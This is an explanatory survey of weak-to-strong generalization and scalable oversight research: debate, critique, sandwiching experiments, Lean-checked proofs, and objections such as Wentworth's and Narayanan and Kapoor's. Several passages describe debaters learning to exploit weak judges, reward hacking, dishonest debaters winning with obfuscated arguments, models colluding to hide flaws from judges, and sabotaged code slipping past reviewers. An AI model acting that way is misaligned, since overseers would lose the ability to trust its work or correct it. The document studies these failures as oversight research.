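*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how training a model to match wrong answers can make it right, using the example of a crude supervisor that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The supervisor labels any text containing the word "incredible" as positive and any text containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled.

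A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words, and may learn nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences does better than the rules on the texts they cover, and reasonably well on the rest.

The difference comes from how each student treats similar texts. Take the review "an incredible waste of time", which the rules wrongly label positive. Suppose the student can hardly distinguish it from four other complaints, which the rules correctly label negative because they contain "horrible". If the student gives all five the same answer, calling them negative fits four of the training labels, while calling them positive fits only one. So it reaches the right answer just by fitting the labels as well as it can. It will probably also call "a dull waste of time" negative, though that review has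 no label.

Lang and colleagues prove limits on the student's error if two conditions hold. Mislabelled or unlabelled examples must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the student must usually give neighbours the same answer. The researchers also show how to check the first condition on real data, although their checks were limited in scope.

By the same reasoning, correction should fail when the supervisor's mistakes are clustered. If reviewers approve every unsafe program that has tidy comments, the programs most like a mislabelled one are mislabelled too, and a student that treats similar programs alike will learn to approve them all. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting in which both the student's earlier training data and the supervisor's labels are biased, and finds that no mixture of the two can generally be relied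 on to give the right answer.

### What pretraining contributes

If the supervisor only draws out what the student already knows, a student with no knowledge should not benefit from the supervision. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 saved copies of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken from successive stages of pretraining. They trained each copy to predict which answers people would find more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a model with about a seventh as many parameters.

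The earliest copies failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and then scores fluctuated without rising further overall. Copies did better the more clearly they already represented the concept. Yao and colleagues measured this clarity with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how well the student did. It was also a better guide than how well the copy predicted text.

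Burns and colleagues had found something similar. On a selection of their language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct answers was right 72 per cent of the time. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of probe was right 78 per cent of the time, close to the 82 per cent achieved by full fine-tuning on correct answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answer easier to find inside the model, even where the model's own output was still wrong.

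Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why pretraining matters. In their simplified setting, learning a concept means turning an arrow until it points in the right direction, in a space with a very large number of dimensions. An arrow with a random starting direction is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to the correct one. The training signal is then too faint to find among the noise, even if every label is correct. Pretraining starts the arrow off roughly the right way, and from there weak labels can improve it. They can't make it perfect, because the bound on the remaining error includes the term

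$$\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where φ measures the supervisor's bias and μ how strongly the task pulls the arrow towards the truth. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter, but more training doesn't reduce it.

The theory treats pretraining as a much simpler statistical procedure than it is, and the language-model tests covered only helpfulness and harmlessness. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that students without pretraining can beat their supervisors in some other mathematical settings, so their claim that pretraining is essential is best read as a claim about language models. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes one way a pretrained student can surpass its supervisor. The student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and gets the hard ones, which the supervisor can't represent, from its own pretraining.

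### Choosing whom to learn from

Supervisors sometimes know things that their students don't, so elicitation isn't the whole explanation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that students gained more from supervisors whose answers were less like their own, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this was because dissimilar supervisors also tended to be much weaker, which left more room to improve, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. If a student can learn from its supervisor as well as draw on its own knowledge, the usual estimate of the student's best possible performance may be too low.

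The most accurate supervisor therefore isn't always the best one. One reviewer might get 15 per cent of programs wrong at random, while another gets 10 per cent wrong, always by approving the same kind of unsafe code. With enough examples, a student model can average out the first reviewer's errors, but it may fully learn the second reviewer's habit of approving that unsafe code.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out exactly which of the supervisor's errors a simple class of students will inherit. Such a student can represent only certain patterns, so it inherits the errors that fit those patterns and filters out the rest. One example compares two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 6 when it can reproduce the larger part of the supervisors' error, and 3 when it can't.

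Developers can't always tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same questions, the same labels from each supervisor and the same trained students. In one, the first supervisor's student has 3 points less squared error than the supervisor, and in the other it has 1 point more. Only the correct answers differ, so developers can't tell from unlabelled data, however much they have, whether the training helped. A limited number of correct answers can be enough, but for superhuman work someone would have to find a way to get them. All of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data, and their results don't cover full fine-tuning of a language model.

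Developers can also change what the student learns from its supervisor. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student that scored 56.7 per cent on a mathematics competition and a smaller model that scored 51.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Training the student to imitate the smaller model lowered the student's score to about 50 per cent. Their method instead compares the smaller model before and after reinforcement learning, and rewards the student for choices that reinforcement learning made more likely. If the smaller model picked a particular next word 10 per cent of the time before and 30 per cent after, the reward for that word is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This method raised the student's score to 63.1 per cent.

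This shows that a weak model can pass on an improvement without passing on its own limitations. But the small model had learned from mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, so the original judgements were sound. The experiment is weaker evidence about tasks where the original judgements are wrong.

### Learning when to trust a label

As of September 2026, weak supervision still typically recovered only part of the gap, according to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026). In *Trust Functions* (2026), Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi get some of the best results by throwing away most of the labels that are likely to be wrong. They first have the weak supervisor answer questions whose correct answers are known. They then train a small network to predict whether each answer is right, based on the supervisor's internal activity at the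 end of the answer. The supervisor next answers new questions of the same type, the network scores each answer, and the strong model trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

In one experiment, the supervisor was a model with 1 billion parameters that got 43.1 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, and the student had 13 billion. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure *recovery* from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. The last column gives the PGR that follows from their figures:

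| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Weak labels with high trust scores | 80.9% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Correct answers | 81.2% | 100% | 1.00 |

The filter clearly worked. The table also shows a weakness of PGR, since the student gets 0.81 here before learning anything from its supervisor. A high PGR can mean that the supervisor elicited a lot, or only that the student was already much better. The recovery figure distinguishes between these two explanations.

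The method did well on mathematics too. A supervisor that solved fewer than 5 per cent of competition problems raised a larger student from 18.9 to 26.6 per cent, close to the 27.4 per cent reached by training on correct answers. On chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues combined the filter with bootstrapping, so that each student became the next one's supervisor. The last student solved 48.2 per cent of the puzzles, while a copy trained on the same number of official solutions solved 40 per cent. The filter favoured easier puzzles, and a chess engine rated some of the moves it kept as better than the official ones, but neither fact fully explains the result. A second family of models did much worse at chess. Its largest model reached 41.5 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent when trained on official solutions.

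The network has to learn from questions with known answers, and it became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It can work on somewhat harder problems than those it learned from, as it did in the mathematics tests. But it relies on reading the supervisor's internal activity, which developers can't do with a human reviewer, so they would need some other sign of when the reviewer is right.

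## The case that AI can help people judge work beyond them

Advocates of scalable oversight want to improve human reviewers' verdicts by giving the reviewers AI models to help them, since developers can't look inside a reviewer to see which verdicts to trust. They expect the help to get better as the models do.

Most of the main ideas date from 2018. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debates between AI models in *AI Safety via Debate*. Christiano and Amodei also worked with Buck Shlegeris on breaking hard tasks into easier ones. Jan Leike suggested training models to help people evaluate other models.

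### Parts, critics and opponents

Someone who wants to know whether a long program is safe can break the question into smaller ones about what each section does, whether it does it correctly, and whether the sections work together properly. AI assistants answer these smaller questions, and the person combines the answers into a verdict on the whole program. Developers then train a model to give such verdicts directly. The new model is a better assistant than the old ones, so the person can use copies of it to tackle a harder question, and then repeat the process.

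This assumes that the task splits into parts a person can judge, and that the person can put the answers back together, which is difficult if they all rest on one hidden assumption, like the ten papers on scheming. Small errors also add up. A million lines of code make 5,000 sections of 200 lines. If a reviewer with AI help judges each section correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 5,000 right is

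$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007,$$

or less than 1 per cent.

In *critique*, one model does the whole task, a second model (the critic) looks for faults in the work, and a person checks the faults it reports. This helps only if the critic finds faults that the person would miss, and the person can tell real faults from invented ones once the critic points them out.

In a *debate*, two models take opposite sides of a question and respond to each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each model learns to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because they assumed that refuting a lie is easier than constructing a convincing one. Debate also gives some protection against invented faults, because the other model benefits from showing they aren't real.

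### From a million steps to one line

Suppose a million-line program moves money between bank accounts and should never let a balance fall below zero. One AI model says it never does. Another gives a counterexample: the owner of an account holding £100 sends someone £100, and the bank charges a £1 fee. The first model replies that the program would refuse the transfer.

Suppose the program takes a million small steps to deal with this request. The judge asks both models what the program will have stored in memory halfway through. If their answers match, the disagreement must arise in the second half, and if not, in the first. Either way, the judge can ignore half of the steps and ask the same question about the rest. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million, about twenty questions lead to a single step where the models agree on what the memory held before and disagree on what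 it holds afterwards. At that step the program runs this line:

`if balance >= amount: approve_transfer()`

The models agree that the balance and the amount are both 100. The first says the line refuses the transfer, and the second says the line approves it. The judge only has to see that 100 is at least 100. The line ignores the fee, so the transfer goes through and the account ends up at −£1. If the first model had lied about a different step, the questions would have led to that step instead.

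The judge has read one line out of a million. But this works only if the honest model can accurately report what the program has done at every point the judge asks about. In this example, the judge could instead have run the transfer in a test environment. Debate would be more useful for questions that no test run can settle, such as whether a research plan is safe to carry out, but those are harder to break into steps.

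### Scoring non-experts against experts

It's hard to test a method for judging work that nobody can judge. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the diamond example, suggested a way round this in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts, who stand in for humans overseeing a superhuman model, try to get good answers with the model's help and without consulting the experts. The experts then score the answers to check whether the method worked. Researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

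In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people talk to a language model while answering difficult questions. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that the participants didn't have time to read in full. The participants did better than either the model or people working alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information had helped.

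In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation, that much of the improvement could have come from people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.

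A little algebra shows why this strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model gets a share *a* right, whichever ones people know. Together they score

$$k + (1-k)a,$$

which is *k*(1 − *a*) more than the model scores alone. If *k* is 30 per cent and *a* is 70 per cent, they get 79 per cent right, a gain of nine percentage points. Yet nobody has caught a single mistake on a question they couldn't have answered alone. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the gain falls to 0.3 points. On questions where people know nothing, it is zero, and those are the questions for which they most need help.

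The explanation doesn't account for all of Bowman and colleagues' results. On the story questions, the length of the conversation made no significant difference, and people could hardly have known the answers already, so the improvement may well have come from talking to the model.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. They got 69 per cent right, while the model alone got 75 per cent. People who also read the model's arguments for both options got 73 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

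People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of things to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

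People with the list got 73 per cent of the questions right, and people without it got 74 per cent. GPT-4 had scored 75 per cent. So each person spent about 16 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even on the twelve questions it had got wrong, though their confidence rose less on those. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as a sign that the model was right. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts thought that only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

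Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of help, on two-option questions, with judges who weren't experts, and they say the results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. Longer debates might do better, and confirmation bias might be weaker when the work is easier to check. The models they used are now several generations old. But they set a useful standard, which is that help with judging should produce better results than accepting the model's answer. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges had met that standard with a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

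### What the early studies left open

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes studies by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024, in which criticism from models helped people find flaws in summaries and in code that models had written. The critics also reported some problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but that the larger models' own work was harder to criticise. Whether critique can still help people judge superhuman models depends partly on which of these effects is stronger.

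The results for debate were mixed from the beginning. Irving and colleagues started with images, having debaters reveal information that helped a limited judge classify a picture. Later researchers often used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't make judges any more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues got better results from debate than from *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that debates between strong models could also help weaker AI judges. But when Kenton and colleagues let the judge see the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently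 better than having the judge answer directly.

These experiments favoured debate in two ways. First, the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, which gave the judge evidence as well as arguments. Quoting helps less when the judge already has all the material, such as a whole program, but can't understand it. Second, the adviser in the one-sided sessions had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would score only 50 per cent. An ordinary assistant defends the answer it reached itself, which will usually be right if the assistant is good.

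### Weak judges on code and logic

In experiments published in 2026, Elasky and Nakasako removed both advantages. Their judges were small AI models that could see the whole problem, and the stronger models could choose which answer to defend. The judges could also decide that both answers were right or both wrong. Over 16 comparisons on programming tasks and visual puzzles, debate did worse than one-sided advice in eleven, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every case, the judges were at least as accurate when they saw only the answers, without the arguments.

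The main problem was that debate made judges approve more wrong answers. In one set of programming tests, GPT-5-nano judged pairs of solutions from the stronger GPT-5-mini. It approved 30 per cent of the wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39 per cent after one-sided defences and 90 per cent after debates. When both solutions were wrong, it reached the correct verdict 62 per cent of the time after one-sided defences but only 11 per cent after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and concluded that one must be right.

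Their one clear success was on the visual puzzles, when each debater wrote four versions of its speech and used the highest-scoring one. This raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for one-sided advice. They suggest that training the debaters might have a similar effect.

In the later study with Goyal, one model proposed a solution, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge then gave a verdict. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The table gives the percentage-point gain over one-sided advice, using a score that a judge can't raise just by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself in the cases it judged correctly.

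| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, with one-sided advice | Checked, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

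Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more right ones. Developers would want this in training, because a model that earns approval for bad work learns to produce more of it. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

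In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a debate that went much as Irving and colleagues had hoped. It concerned a program that had to build a tree, a set of *n* points branching out from a single root. Each point is counted together with everything below it, and the sum of these counts had to equal a given number *s*. The program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, so it missed some impossible requests.

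Without a critic, the judge tried the problem's examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail, with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest total for a tree of three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, from a root with two points below it, so a total of 3 is impossible. The program's test would have accepted it. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

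In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which wasn't in the code, and confidently dismissed the objection. Even when a debate comes down to something simple, the judge still has to check the evidence.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first comment. Removing the later speeches changed no more than 6 per cent of verdicts in the pairings where debate had helped, so these results are better evidence for critique than for debate. Weak judges may also do better when the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent compared with debate, but two stronger groups of judges did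 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse.

### People as judges

Debate has had better results with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, on topics most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

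People who had read a debate were still wrong more than four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. Their accuracy started below 50 per cent partly because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate seems to have corrected some of those beliefs without making people reliable. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. When the final question was about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

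AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't meet the standard Recchia and colleagues set, because the single adviser had to defend the wrong statement half the time.

These 2026 experiments used models that hadn't been trained to debate, although the original proposal depends on such training. Carro and colleagues mention two recent studies that did train models to debate. Wells and colleagues improved models' mathematical reasoning by training them in debates before a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* (earning rewards without doing what the developers wanted) than standard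 training on AI feedback.

Irving thinks any judge of fixed strength will have this problem if training goes on long enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared it to training a Go program against a single weak opponent. The program learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player.

### As the gap widens

Help that works today may not work once models are much further ahead of their judges. In 2025, Engels and colleagues tested this with four games in which a weaker player oversees a stronger one: debate, Mafia (a party game about finding out who is lying), a game involving code with a hidden weakness, and a war game. They wanted to know how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains.

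They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. On that scale, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}.$$

The Elo formula uses the same kind of curve as the reward model's rule for preferences. A player 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time, and a player 800 points behind about 1 per cent. In oversight, the rules can also favour one side. For example, a judge who only has to check one line of a program has an easier job than the model that wrote it.

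One way to keep the gap small is to work up in stages from a trusted model, much like the bootstrapping that Burns and colleagues used for chess puzzles. For a gap of a given size, debate gave this approach a better chance of success than the other three games did. But in all four games, the chance fell as the model at the top got stronger. The risk also builds up over the stages. If each stage had a 90 per cent chance of success, all ten stages in a series would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time.

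### Irving and Yudkowsky

Irving is worried about a problem from early experiments with people. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways for the dishonest side to win, but there was one she couldn't fix. A debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that if there were a flaw, the opponent should be able to point to it.

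This is called an *obfuscated argument*. In the bank example, the second model would rate it as nearly certain that the account could fall below zero but couldn't work out what the program would have stored in memory halfway through, so the judge's questions wouldn't settle the disagreement. Irving thinks the same problem could affect every form of scalable oversight once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise, and he doesn't know of a good solution. He has also written that later experiments were underpowered to detect the problem. Present models become less accurate after a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, while people can argue for hours. That may be one reason the later speeches made so little difference in the tests on code and logic.

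In August 2026, Irving and Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by naming beliefs that the other might reject and showing with their hands how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligent AI. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

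Both men think that today's methods could fail, but they disagree about whether people can fix them in time. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argued that people can't check a sufficiently powerful plan. He also objected to setting AI systems against each other, because he expects sufficiently intelligent systems to find a way to cooperate. Debate might avoid the need to check the whole plan, since the judge only has to rule on the step in dispute. But debate would fail if the two models had agreed to hide something, and critique would fail if the critic were helping to hide it.

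Irving told 80,000 Hours that no method now in use definitely works at scale. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, and he wants AI companies to slow down now. But he hopes mathematical proofs and small experiments can show which methods would fail and which would work, early enough for developers to change what they do. He also thinks success may not require a perfect method. If a model is good enough when it passes human ability, it might help train its successors well, and they might do the same for theirs. He thinks it's also possible that the model won't be quite good enough, in which case each generation could be worse than the last.

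## The case that the problem is overstated

Irving and Yudkowsky both think the problem is hard, but others think it is less serious. Some point out that people can often check work they could never have produced. Some expect ordinary institutions to keep AI under control even if nobody fully understands it, and some think trained networks already tend to learn what their trainers meant. These arguments are separate, so a flaw in one doesn't refute the others.

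### Easier to check than to make

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that in many fields evaluating work is easier than producing it. A football fan can see who is winning without being able to play, and a shopper can compare two phones without being able to build either. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where a puzzle may take a long time to solve but a finished grid is trivial to check. Computer scientists formalize the idea with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

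Leike wanted AI to do most of the research on making AI safe, while people concentrated on evaluating it. He admitted that research is notoriously hard to judge, but thought reviewers still manage it to some extent. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, might take 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of its papers, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree

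$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625,$$

or 62.5 per cent of the time. So the reviews do carry information, though not a great deal, and two committees can also agree on a mistake.

Leike himself listed exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. If reviewers can't safely run a suspicious program, writing a new one might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in the original. But he also thought that doubts about checking go too far, because if nobody could tell good safety research from bad, a person who solved the problem without any AI couldn't convince anyone else.

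### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics now provides the best example for Leike's view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a particular function equals zero, and it helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than 40 working years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

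Lean breaks a proof into very small steps, and a program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows, by one of a fixed set of logical rules, from the axioms or something already proved. Checking a longer proof takes more time but no more judgement. Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

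A kernel can have bugs, and as recently as that August, Lean's developers had described one that affected its reliability. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of the checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

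This is about as clear a case as one could ask for of people confirming work that is beyond them. But the checkers guarantee only that a particular statement follows from the axioms, and somebody still has to make sure that it is the right statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years working with Lean, gives an example on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

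`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on. But the theorem covers only positive whole numbers, while ℕ in Lean includes 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

Lean would catch that mistake, because it would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematical papers it published in October, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never said that it did.) One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

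The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit his proof, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*. Other theorems are harder to state. The AI-written Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the catalogue's most irregular entries.

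### Stating what it means to be honest

A developer who wanted this kind of certainty about an AI model would need a formal statement of what the model is supposed to do. Some software has one. For the program that moves money between bank accounts, it might be:

$$\text{for every account } a \text{ and sequence of requests } r, \quad \text{balance}(a, r) \ge 0$$

A proof checker could confirm that a million-line program obeys this rule without anyone having to read the program. But a program that refuses every transfer also obeys the rule, so the bank would have to add rules about which transfers must go through.

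A checker can only work with terms that somebody has defined mathematically, and nobody has defined a model's beliefs in terms of its weights. It therefore can't check a specification of honesty such as "whenever the model asserts something, it believes it". A developer could replace belief with a substitute, such as the reading of a linear probe. The proof would then show that the model's answers always match the probe, but people would still have to judge whether the probe detects belief.

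This matters more if AI improves fastest at whatever a computer can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that the ability might not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and code. Either way, a certificate for work that a computer can check is little evidence of how well people can judge work that it can't.

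A certificate also doesn't explain anything. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein soon wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with help from AI, but by 22 November it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. The lack of explanation may be temporary. Within days, researchers at Anthropic had cut the Lean code to 76,000 lines, which a person could read in about ten weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have also unpacked an earlier AI proof of a related result.

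The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, have changed their rules because of this gap. They say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions to the 2027 conference must include a video of an author explaining the work. A mathematician can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, but a developer who relies on a safety guarantee needs to know what it assumes, because the guarantee stops applying when the assumptions fail.

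### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that checking a solution isn't generally easier than producing one. He thinks people believe otherwise because they have a biased sample of problems in mind. The formal version of the principle concerns NP, a class that contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It therefore means only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy, which is much less useful to someone who doesn't know whether checking will be easy.

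His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, for instance by telling a computer to print "hello" and do nothing else. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, so checking answers to this task is impossible in general, even though producing one is trivial.

A reader replied that customers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. If they can't tell whether a program will stop, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. The reader added that flaws in software may be hard to find but are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, which is what critics and debaters are supposed to do. The reader had looked at entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought a layperson could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after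 an explanation.

Wentworth answered that someone trying to deceive a customer will look for a bad program that seems obviously fine. He also thought the lack of known counterexamples was weak evidence, since people wouldn't notice flaws they couldn't recognise. He said reviewing papers seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel qualified to do it if missing an error carried the death penalty. The reader replied that hardly anyone would feel qualified to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching cheats is enough for people to delegate work.

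They are both right, about different kinds of work. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 per cent of sabotaged programs. A contractor who sends ten of them will almost certainly get caught, because the chance that at least one fails the review is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97.$$

But a single sabotaged program has a 70 per cent chance of getting through, which matters if one is enough to do irreversible harm. The reader's argument covers most of what people now delegate to AI, but not the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Carlsmith, in which people may be unable to recover from the first failure.

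### Control without understanding

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would object to describing the problem this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be similarly slow to adopt AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to see what goes wrong.

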